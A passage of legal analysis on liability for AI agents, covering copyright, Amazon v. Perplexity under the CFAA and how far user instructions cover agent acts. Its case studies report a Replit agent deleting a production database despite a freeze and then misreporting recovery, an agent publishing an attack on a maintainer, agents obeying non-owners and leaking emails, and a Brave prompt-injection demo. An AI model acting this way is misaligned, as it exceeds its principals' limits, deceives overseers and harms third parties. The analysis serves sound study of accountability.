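Courts firmly accept that secondary liability requires a direct infringer. McMahon treated this as a condition of every secondary theory in the Cohere case. A California court at first dismissed the music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic because the publishers alleged only that unidentified users might ask for their lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). But a claimant does not have to sue the direct infringer, or even know who it is. *Grokster*,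 as reproduced on Open Casebook, justifies secondary liability partly by the difficulty of suing every infringer. In variant 4 of the newsletter example, whoever wrote the hidden text could therefore be the direct infringer even if nobody finds them. The argument depends on a case with no direct infringer, known or unknown.

The usual reply is that even an innocent user infringes, because copyright liability is strict. Michael Goodyear's 2024 essay *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a hypothetical student, Shane, who asks Claude for a love song, sets the lyrics to music and posts a recording on YouTube, unaware that they resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane could still owe damages. The Congressional Research Service gives the usual range as $750 to $30,000 per work, with up to $150,000 for wilful infringement.

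But as *Netcom* showed, a claimant must still prove that the defendant made the copy. Shane is an easy case because he sang the words and posted the recording himself, so it hardly matters who "made" the lyrics. If an agent also does the posting, the user's only act may be a lawful request.

Even so, a user who tells an agent to publish something has asked for publication, if not for copying. A magazine that commissions an original article and unknowingly prints a plagiarized one still infringes. A court could treat the user of a publishing agent the same way. The user could answer that a magazine can read the text before printing it. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, a business professor replying to Goodyear argues that users should check AI output with plagiarism software before sharing it. That is reasonable advice for Shane, but it does not help a user whose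 agent publishes the text before showing it to anyone.

The statement about providers is the weakest of the four, because the cases do not show that a provider escapes direct liability when its system copies something nobody asked for. In the cases that excused a provider, someone else had supplied the material or ordered the copy. When no customer had ordered the copies, as with Cablevision's buffered programmes and MP3tunes's album covers, courts attributed them to the provider. If anything, the cases suggest that the less the user had to do with a copy, the more likely it is that the provider made it.

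A provider also weakens its position if it blames the user when facing a direct claim but says that no user infringed when facing a secondary one. Together, these arguments imply that nobody made the copy, which judges may be reluctant to accept when the provider's own system produced it. The risk that no one is liable is real mainly under a strict version of the button test, in which the court considers only who or what pressed the button and finds that the model did.

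### Goodyear's proposal

Goodyear thinks the gap is the normal result. Some users deliberately try to extract protected text, and some developers might build a system that is almost certain to infringe. But most users do not intend to infringe, most providers try to prevent it, and neither can predict or explain a particular output. He compares this to the Copyright Office's refusal to register AI-generated works, which rests on the view that neither the user nor the developer has enough control over the works' expression.

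This account defines volition more strictly than the courts do, since none of the three tests requires an intention to infringe. The comparison with registration is also doubtful, because someone can make a copy without being an author. A person who photocopies a novel, for example, controls none of its expression but still makes a copy.

His remedy is to change the fourth statement. Courts would treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person, much as they treat a company, and hold that it infringed directly. The system has no money, so the claimant would recover from a developer or user who was secondarily liable. A developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would have to take steps to prevent similar infringements, a duty that Goodyear calls "notice-and-revision". Anyone who encouraged the system to infringe would also be liable, probably including the deployer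 in variant 3, which told its agent to reproduce sources at length.

Goodyear wrote before *Cox*, and the decision undermines the main part of his plan. Notice-and-revision would make a developer liable for knowing about a problem and not acting, and the Supreme Court rejected that basis for liability. Congress would now have to create a duty to act on notice. Vicarious liability, meanwhile, might have more effect than he wanted. A developer has far more control over its own model than Nvidia had over its customers, so if the model were the infringer, a developer that profited directly from the copying could be liable without notice.

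In a reply, a University of Texas law professor calls the fictitious person a "clever conceptual scarecrow" that hides the real issue of what to expect from AI companies. The professor thinks liability for every infringing output would lead companies to block many lawful uses, while a duty to answer individual complaints would not account for the companies' control over the system's design. The professor instead proposes a negligence standard, which copyright law currently lacks. Under that standard, a company would avoid liability by taking reasonable precautions when designing its system.

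### The article that should have been a summary

In variant 2 of the newsletter example, the writer asked for a summary in new words, but the agent published the newspaper's article instead. The request was lawful because anyone may report an article's facts in different phrasing and a different arrangement. A summary that closely follows an article's wording and structure can infringe, and McMahon let the publishers pursue Cohere over such summaries, but the writer had not asked for one.

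Suppose a court holds that the writer is nevertheless the direct infringer for ordering the publication. The newspaper could then try to hold the deployer or the developer secondarily liable. In late 2025 it might have succeeded by showing the developer knew its model sometimes copied articles when users asked for summaries. After *Cox*, that knowledge is not enough. Neither company encouraged the copying, and an agent that researches and writes news items has many lawful uses. A vicarious claim against the deployer would be somewhat stronger, since the deployer could have required approval before publication. But if the writer pays a flat subscription, the deployer earns nothing extra from the copying, and the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about Cox's monthly fees would probably defeat the claim. The writer, who had the least power to prevent the copying, would then be the only one liable.

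If the court instead holds that the writer did not make the copy, the secondary claims fail because there is no direct infringer. The newspaper then has to prove, probably by relying on *MP3tunes*, that the deployer or the developer made the copy itself. If the court rejects that argument too, the newspaper has no copyright claim against anyone, even though the newsletter contains its article almost word for word.

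## Who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing

An agent must open a newspaper's page before it can copy the article, so a newspaper that cannot prove who made the copy may object to the visit instead. The main American law on such visits is an anti-hacking statute that covers anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply it to an AI agent. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's website. Perplexity argued, as it has in its copyright cases, that the user was the one who acted, and this time the court agreed.

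### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, but has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. A model there determines the next step and sends back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser, for example by clicking a button. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon. According to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court found the clearest account of this process in a brief from EFF, Mozilla and others, who stated that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

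The Assistant can buy things because it works inside a browser already logged in to the user's account. Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, explains in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* that such an agent has to act as the user, but can do so without the user's passwords leaving the computer.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's agents in its store. After the release, it tried to block them, and on 31 October 2025 it sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. In it, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called the user-agent string, and Comet's identified it as Chrome, which made it hard for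 Amazon to tell the Assistant from a human shopper and block it.

### The anti-hacking statute and the March injunction

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what Amazon had to prove about Perplexity:

1. It intentionally accessed a computer.
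2. It did so without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", a category that includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also relied on a similar Californian statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else to.

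Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's password-protected pages and to destroy the data it had collected there. She thought Perplexity probably had permission from users to enter their accounts, but not from Amazon. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal.

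### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

Chesney had focused on permission. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel on 4 August, thought she had erred on the first element, access. If Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, it did not matter whether Amazon had forbidden it to. Smith took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database.

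According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the panel first considered whether Perplexity's own computers had accessed Amazon's. They had not, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's computers.

The panel then considered whether Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as its tool. Amazon argued that it had, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions at each step. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the site. The panel did not rule on that comparison. It accepted that Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but held that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the user had entered them with the Assistant's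 help.

The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person, which rules out the Assistant itself. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That sentence has attracted the most attention, but it leaves open whether the user or Perplexity accessed the site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the definition of "whoever" that Smith cited, which covers companies as well as individuals. That definition rules out the Assistant but not Perplexity. After calling the Assistant a tool, the court still had to decide whether it was the user's tool or Perplexity's, because the user had set the goal and Perplexity's servers had supplied the steps. The court chose the user, mainly because of how the data travelled.

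Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applied even though nobody was prosecuting Perplexity, because the same words govern criminal and civil cases. Congress had wanted to stop people breaking into computers, and the panel thought Amazon's interpretation strayed far from that purpose. It could also make criminals of ordinary shoppers, which the panel doubted Congress had intended. The law firm Shumaker explains that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a customer who asked it to do so might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting.

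The Californian claim failed for the same reason, but the opinion is less convincing here. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) quotes the state's definition of access, which includes "causing input to" a computer. A server that directs a browser to click on a product seems to cause input to Amazon's computers, whether or not it enters them. Smith acknowledged that the definition was broader but said the focus was still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. That does not explain why the user alone caused it. In copyright, a court using the causation test could find that both had.

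Amazon also lost on the other requirements for an injunction. The panel considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a bad shopping experience. An injunction would also "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

### Power Ventures and the company that ignored a letter

Amazon's best precedent was the Ninth Circuit's own decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Users voluntarily gave it their Facebook login details, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with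 that company, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA.

As in *Power Ventures*, Comet's users had let a company's agent into their accounts, and Perplexity had ignored a letter. The panel distinguished the earlier case on two grounds. It was mostly about authorization, and the court had assumed, without much analysis, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures had also directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, whereas Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

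A 2022 trial court decision, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, was more helpful to Perplexity. It concerned a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge held that this was not access. Smith admitted that the Assistant did more than collect data. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that the two products shared the decisive feature, which was that the provider's servers did not communicate directly with the website's.

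Kieran McCarthy, who had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the reversal but noted that it did not overturn *Power Ventures*. A company that does access a website can therefore still become a trespasser by ignoring a letter telling it to stop. EFF objects to this part of the law because it would let a company make research on its own service criminal by writing to the researchers. The researchers might, for example, be using several test accounts to check whether the service shows different housing offers to people of different races.

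A few weeks before the ruling, the law professor Orin Kerr suggested another way to decide cases about shared accounts. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, he describes giving his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments. He argues that she had his permission to enter because she was acting for him, and would have lost it if she had used the password for her own purposes. On that approach, Perplexity might not have violated the CFAA even if it had accessed Amazon's computers, as long as it was only doing its users' shopping. It would be at greater legal risk if it had used the visits to gather data for itself. A court could decide whose purpose a visit served without tracing network connections, but it would have to deal with the holding in *Power Ventures* that users' consent was not enough.

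### What the court left open

The opinion is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, adding that the panel was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also declined to say whether a developer could itself be found to have accessed a website on other facts, or if it had more control. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

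The panel also mentioned in a footnote, but did not resolve, the parties' dispute over whether Perplexity changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon began blocking it. Rescorla thinks Amazon overstates the importance of the string. Websites often treat unfamiliar browsers badly, so new browsers identify themselves as an established one, and Vivaldi and Brave also present themselves as Chrome much of the time. That explanation is persuasive if Comet has used Chrome's string for compatibility since its release, but not if Perplexity changed the string specifically to get past Amazon's block. Only evidence of when and why Perplexity adopted the string can show which happened.

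On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the Ninth Circuit's judges. *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Amazon's argument that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that its ruling might "occupy the field" because so few others exist. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

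### Brown's comparison with Netcom

*When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the lawyer Evan Brown's blog internetcases, connects the panel's reasoning to copyright's volitional conduct doctrine, which the panel itself did not use. Brown argues that the judges in this case and in *Netcom*, the Usenet case, looked past the machine to the person whose purposeful act had set it going. He thinks the link to that person is even closer with Comet, because its user deliberately sends the agent to achieve something.

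Brown finds three considerations behind *Netcom*, *Aereo* and the Perplexity ruling:

- how specifically the person defined the goal, as opposed to leaving the means open
- whether the system was a general one or built to produce the result that creates liability
- how far the event followed from ordinary, foreseeable use, and not from a path the provider had engineered

Brown uses the last of these to explain why Aereo lost and Netcom won. Aereo had built its system around retransmitting broadcasts, whereas Netcom's copies were a by-product of running any Usenet server. He places Comet nearer to Netcom because a user can point the Assistant at any website. Changing the user-agent string to defeat Amazon's block would move Comet towards Aereo. An agent that made up credentials or bypassed a paywall the user could not otherwise pass would also be closer to Aereo. Brown would look at whether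 an agent's design targets the particular restriction that the law protects, and would give little weight to how autonomous the agent is, because autonomy will only increase.

This is a useful way to think about the disguise, which the panel's reasoning about network traffic does not address. But Brown's second factor fits the copyright cases imperfectly, because Cablevision won even though its recorder existed only to copy television programmes. His claim about the closeness of the link is also too general. The user in *Netcom* typed or pasted the exact words that the servers copied. A Comet user who asks for a particular product on Amazon is almost as specific, but one who asks the Assistant to find a birthday present has chosen neither the product nor the shop.

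Amazon's petition for rehearing relied on requests of that second kind. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon gave the example of a user who says only "order paper towels". In this example, Perplexity's system selects Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argued that this user "never chose to visit the Amazon store" and so could not have accessed it.

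The panel's reasoning is easiest to accept for the user it described, who directs the Assistant to find an item on Amazon. In Amazon's example, the user chose neither the website nor any page on it. Under the panel's test that user still entered the site, because the user's browser made the connection. One can sensibly argue that someone who stores an Amazon login in a browser and then asks it to buy household goods should expect a visit to Amazon, but that concerns what the user could foresee, and the panel's test was about who entered. The ruling is easy to apply but a poor guide to who made the decision, because the result is the same whether the user named Amazon or had never thought of it.

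### The objection from system design

Some agents run in a browser on the provider's servers, and the user sends a request and waits for the result. If Perplexity moved the Assistant to its servers, the user would type the same words, the model would choose the same steps, and Amazon would receive the same clicks. But Perplexity's computers would now contact Amazon's directly, so the panel's first finding would no longer hold and *Power Ventures* would be much harder to distinguish. Ropes & Gray expect that such a design "may yield a different result".

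Copyright courts have given less weight to where the machine is. Netcom and Cablevision both won even though the copying happened on their own equipment. A court that followed those decisions could hold that a user accesses Amazon through a rented browser just as much as through one on a home computer. The Ninth Circuit could still reach that conclusion, but none of the reasons it gave for ruling in Perplexity's favor supports it.

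At the June hearing, Amazon also centred its argument on the location of the machine, but drew the opposite conclusion. Its lawyer told the judges that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops", so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Rescorla answers that the connection is just one way to engineer the product. Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could instead ship a smaller one inside the browser. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would object just as much. Even then, Perplexity could control much of what the agent did through updates.

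Rescorla's next example, which is awkward for the panel, is a company that routes its own traffic through other people's computers, as some firms that harvest data from websites do. The website then receives a connection from a private home, but most engineers would say that the company is visiting. Comet's basic structure would not prevent Perplexity from sending a user's browser commands unrelated to the user's request, though Rescorla does not suggest that Perplexity does this. He argues that traffic from a user's computer does not prove that the user controls that traffic.

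The ruling also gives providers a reason to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit, as Wilson Sonsini advises. This design moves the legal risk from the company to its customers without necessarily changing what the agent does. Aereo used separate antennas for a similar purpose, and the Supreme Court disregarded them. Courts would find it harder to disregard such a design under the CFAA, because "access", as *Van Buren* defines it, is narrower than the Copyright Act's language about transmitting by any device or process.

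A test based on network design still has advantages. The statute is about entering computers, and it is usually easy to establish which computer connected to which. People also need to know in advance whether they are committing a crime. A test of real control would require a court to reconstruct who influenced each step, and ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* warns that the records may be divided between the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. These are strong reasons to use the test for a criminal statute. They are much weaker in copyright or negligence, where an honest mistake does not lead to prison and the law is not confined to the moment of entry, so other courts should be slow to adopt the panel's answer in those areas.

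Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling in McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at everything a provider does to help its users. He cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). The facts are murky, but as he understands them, a company supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and it relayed their requests through a range of internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against the company on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that at some point a provider helps so much that it becomes the party that acts. He calls that line "currently invisible" and says finding it case by case will be expensive and inconsistent.

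### What the ruling means for users

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may have a claim against the user. The panel wanted to protect shoppers from becoming accomplices to Perplexity's hacking, so it treated them as the only ones who had accessed Amazon. It did not say whether their access was lawful.

Most users are probably safe under the CFAA. Amazon has given them accounts, and *Van Buren* held that a person who is allowed to see information does not break the law by looking at it for an improper purpose. A shopper who sends an agent to a page the shopper may open seems to be in that position. Someone who continued after a personal warning from Amazon would be at greater risk, because *Power Ventures* might then apply to them. Intent also matters, and a user whose agent obeys hidden text on a web page and opens an account the user never mentioned has not intentionally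 accessed that account. Rescorla describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which asking Comet to summarize a Reddit page let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email, and the natural defendant in that case is the attacker.

Contract law is more likely to cause trouble for users. The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which require agents to identify themselves. A customer whose agent hides its identity may be in breach without knowing it, since the provider chose the user-agent string. Such contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA, but a trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Amazon has little to gain from suing individual shoppers,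 though it could close their accounts. Rescorla thinks websites pursue the software company to avoid going after customers one by one.

People also disagree about whether websites should be able to refuse agents at all. In its petition, quoted by MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon said website owners were "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents in their systems. News/Media Alliance (2026) sided with Amazon, telling the court that news publishers could not survive online without control over access to their content. Rescorla warns that if a website can dictate which software its visitors use and sue the company that makes it, the same reasoning would let it sue the maker of a browser with a built-in ad blocker. Goldman does not want people to need a lawyer before visiting a website, but he also asks why the law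 should ignore a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

In the newsletter example, suppose that the newspaper keeps its article behind a subscriber login and forbids agents, and that the writer is a subscriber. If the agent runs in the writer's own browser, then under the panel's reasoning the writer accessed the website in variants 1 and 2, where the writer picked the article. The same is probably true in variants 3 and 4, although the writer asked only for an item and may not have expected the agent to open that newspaper. If the agent runs on the deployer's servers, the deployer may have accessed the website in all four variants.

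None of this determines who copied the article. In variant 2, the writer sent the agent to the page and asked for a summary, so the writer could be responsible for the visit without being responsible for the copying that followed. The deployer could not defend itself against the newspaper's copyright claim merely by proving that the writer's browser had opened the page.

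## How much of an agent's act the user's instruction covers

The Ninth Circuit's test for access gives the same result whether a shopper names a product on Amazon or says only "order paper towels". Many other legal tests depend on the details of what the user asked for. Copyright's control test depends partly on who selected the work, and in his comparison with *Netcom*, Evan Brown considers how specifically the person defined the goal. An instruction can specify nearly all of an act or almost none of it, and sometimes the agent does what the user told it not to do.

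### Degrees of instruction

With an exact command, the user specifies the act itself. With an open goal, the user names a result and the agent chooses the means. With a standing delegation, the user gives the agent a continuing role, so the user does not know what the individual tasks will be. A forbidden act is one the user told the agent not to do.

| Degree | Example for a newsletter agent | What the user decided about copying an article |
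|---|---|---|
| Exact command | "Put this article in Friday's issue, word for word" | That it should happen |
| Open goal | "Write an item on this story" | Nothing |
| Standing delegation | "Run the newsletter and don't ask me about each issue" | Nothing, and the user may never hear of the article |
| Forbidden act | "Write an item, but do not copy anyone's text" | That it should not happen |

From the first row to the third, the model makes a growing share of the decisions. In the last row, the user made a decision about copying and the agent went against it, so that row is not part of the progression.

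One request can also cover different parts of the same act to different degrees. In variant 1 of the newsletter example, the writer gave an exact command to copy but left open how to find the text. In variant 2, the writer ordered an item in new words, which ruled out copying. The writers in variants 3 and 4 set an open goal and expressed no view on copying. Asking which features of an act the user specified is therefore more useful than asking whether the user "authorized" it.

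### The Replit agent and the code freeze

On Replit, people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app there. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

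No reading of Lemkin's instructions covers the deletion. But users contribute to an outcome in other ways too. Lemkin had put real records into the app, and he kept using the agent after it had ignored him. On 17 July, the day before he announced the deletion, he posted that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day", according to TechTarget. His prohibition is good evidence of what he wanted, but by then he had less reason to expect the agent to obey it.

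Replit had more effective ways to prevent the deletion. Its platform used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realized and wondered if it should have. The platform also had no way to enforce a freeze and no planning-only mode, so even a question went to an agent that could alter live records. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. This change shows that Replit could build a barrier when the user could only type a warning, though it does not prove that the earlier design was careless.

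The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he did. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described how to undo database changes. If Lemkin had given up on the data, his failure to read the guide would have contributed to its permanent loss, but not to the deletion.

The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news reports emphasized, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation, and this one had just written a plausible but false account of the backups.

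### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike Lemkin, who was watching his agent closely, the person behind the agent "MJ Rathbun" was hardly watching it at all. In February 2026 the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

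The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, and so was both its deployer and its user. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the corrections. The operator also told it to create a website, blog frequently about its work, and schedule and manage its own reminders. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published.

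If that is true, the operator's instructions covered only part of the act. The operator had told the agent to publish posts, to write about its dealings with other programmers, and to do both without asking for approval. Nobody had told it to research Shambaugh and attack his character. The agent's configuration file, called a "soul" document, is harder to classify. It included guidance to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be "an asshole". Attacking a critic is one foreseeable way to follow that guidance, though the file contained no order to do so.

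The operator may not have written all of the agent's soul document. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this document, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. Other lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!"

Shambaugh weighed the evidence on who had directed the attack. The agent's public log shows regular activity, day and night, for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. Long posts followed one another faster than a person could have researched and written them. However, the operator could have sent messages during those hours, and also remained anonymous, released no private logs, and left the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing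 as an AI. These are the victim's personal estimates, though he sets out evidence for and against each possibility.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a great deal for liability, because an operator who did not order it was at most careless about the risk of one. Shambaugh argues that the question matters less than people think, since easy and untraceable harassment is bad in either case, which is reasonable as a warning to the public.

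### People who set vague goals

Both users said they had not wanted what happened. Other users may leave a goal vague because they hope the agent will do something they would rather not ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six after rolling a one paid five cents extra. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report them.

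| How the participant gave the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation: reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate and produced very similar results among those who did. Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" has to spell out the lie, whereas people using the dial could ask for money and leave the program to misreport the roll.

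The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. The researchers counted participants as honest only if they set the seven-position dial to the accuracy end, so a person who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. Their main findings held when they measured the size of the misreporting instead. A bigger limitation is that the program could raise profits only by misreporting. In most real tasks, there are honest ways to pursue a goal such as "get me more subscribers", so choosing that goal is much weaker evidence of the user's motives.

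Ordinary written prompts gave people less deniability than the dial. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, and by their own classification about a quarter of the instructions requested cheating, much as in the rule-writing group. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In this task and a similar one about tax, human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and these rates may not apply to current ones. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's request, which a deployer can add automatically.

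A court that looks only at the words of an instruction would therefore be too lenient with some dishonest users. It should also consider what the user expected, since there is often evidence of this. For example, a user who sees an agent invent customer reviews and leaves the goal unchanged has accepted that method, unlike the newsletter writer in variant 2, who saw nothing before publication.

### Instructions from people other than the owner

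An agent that can receive messages may also take instructions from people who have no right to give them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and file storage, and left their use of tools mostly unrestricted. Each agent had an "owner", who configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty researchers, most of them "non-owners" of any given agent, spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

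The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it did not look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and requested a table of recent emails, specifying the columns. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A third agent was asked by a non-owner to delete a message containing a secret. It had no tool for that, so it reset its email setup with the non-owner's approval. This cut off its own access to the owner's account but left the message on the mail provider's server.

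Agents also refused to forge a sender's address or alter stored emails, and one rejected more than fourteen variations of a fake claim of authority. The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it cannot show how often they occur.

In the email case, the exact command came from a stranger. The owner had delegated the handling of a mailbox, which does not include opening it to anyone who asks. If the disclosure harms someone, the person who requested the table is the obvious first defendant, like the author of the hidden text in variant 4. Shapira and colleagues also list the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers and the model's provider, and do not choose among them. Their explanation of the failure supports looking at the people who design these systems. As with prompt injection, the model has to distinguish instructions from other text. A sentence naming the owner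 does not let it verify who is writing, but a login check outside the model can establish that.

### Measuring a contribution by running the task again

A lawyer who wanted to separate these contributions would start with the record of the user's messages, the deployer's standing instructions, the pages and emails the agent read, and each step it took. Sometimes that is enough. If the words "reproduce sources at length" appear only in the deployer's instructions, the deployer clearly wrote them. But the record does not show whether the agent would have copied the article without that instruction.

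An investigator can remove the user's instruction and run the task again to test whether it contributed to the harm. A single rerun proves little, because agents running on the same model can behave differently. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two such agents to move a file, and one agreed while the other refused. With many reruns, the investigator can compare how often the harm occurs with and without the instruction.

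A formal definition of blame uses the same comparison. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome:

difference = probability of the harm after the action − probability of the harm after an alternative

If the alternative is no safer, the difference counts as zero. If the alternative would have cost the person more, the definition multiplies the difference by (N − extra cost) / N, where N is larger than any of the costs. This reduces the score, since people do not usually blame someone for failing to give up their life to save another. A larger N makes cost matter less. A person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score across all the alternatives they had.

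In a made-up version of variant 3, an investigator runs the writer's request 100 times with the deployer's instruction to reproduce sources at length, and the agent publishes the newspaper's article in 12 runs. Without the instruction, it does so in 2 of 100. The difference is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. If leaving out the instruction would have cost the deployer nothing, the deployer's score is 0.10. If it would have cost 2 units in lost customers, and N is 10, the score falls to 0.10 × 8/10 = 0.08.

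The 10-point difference is evidence that the instruction made copying more likely by a large factor. If the reruns are representative, at least ten of every twelve copies made under the instruction would not have happened without it. The newspaper could therefore argue that the instruction probably caused the copying in its case, even though the agent usually did not copy.

Dividing fault by percentage also depends on things a rerun cannot measure, such as how careless each party was, so the figure does not mean that the deployer bears 10% of the fault, or ten-twelfths of it. With only 100 runs on each side, the usual margin of error puts the true difference between about 3 and 17 points. The figure also depends on what the instruction is compared with. Comparing it with silence answers a different question from comparing it with "always summarize in new words", which might have reduced the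 copying to zero.

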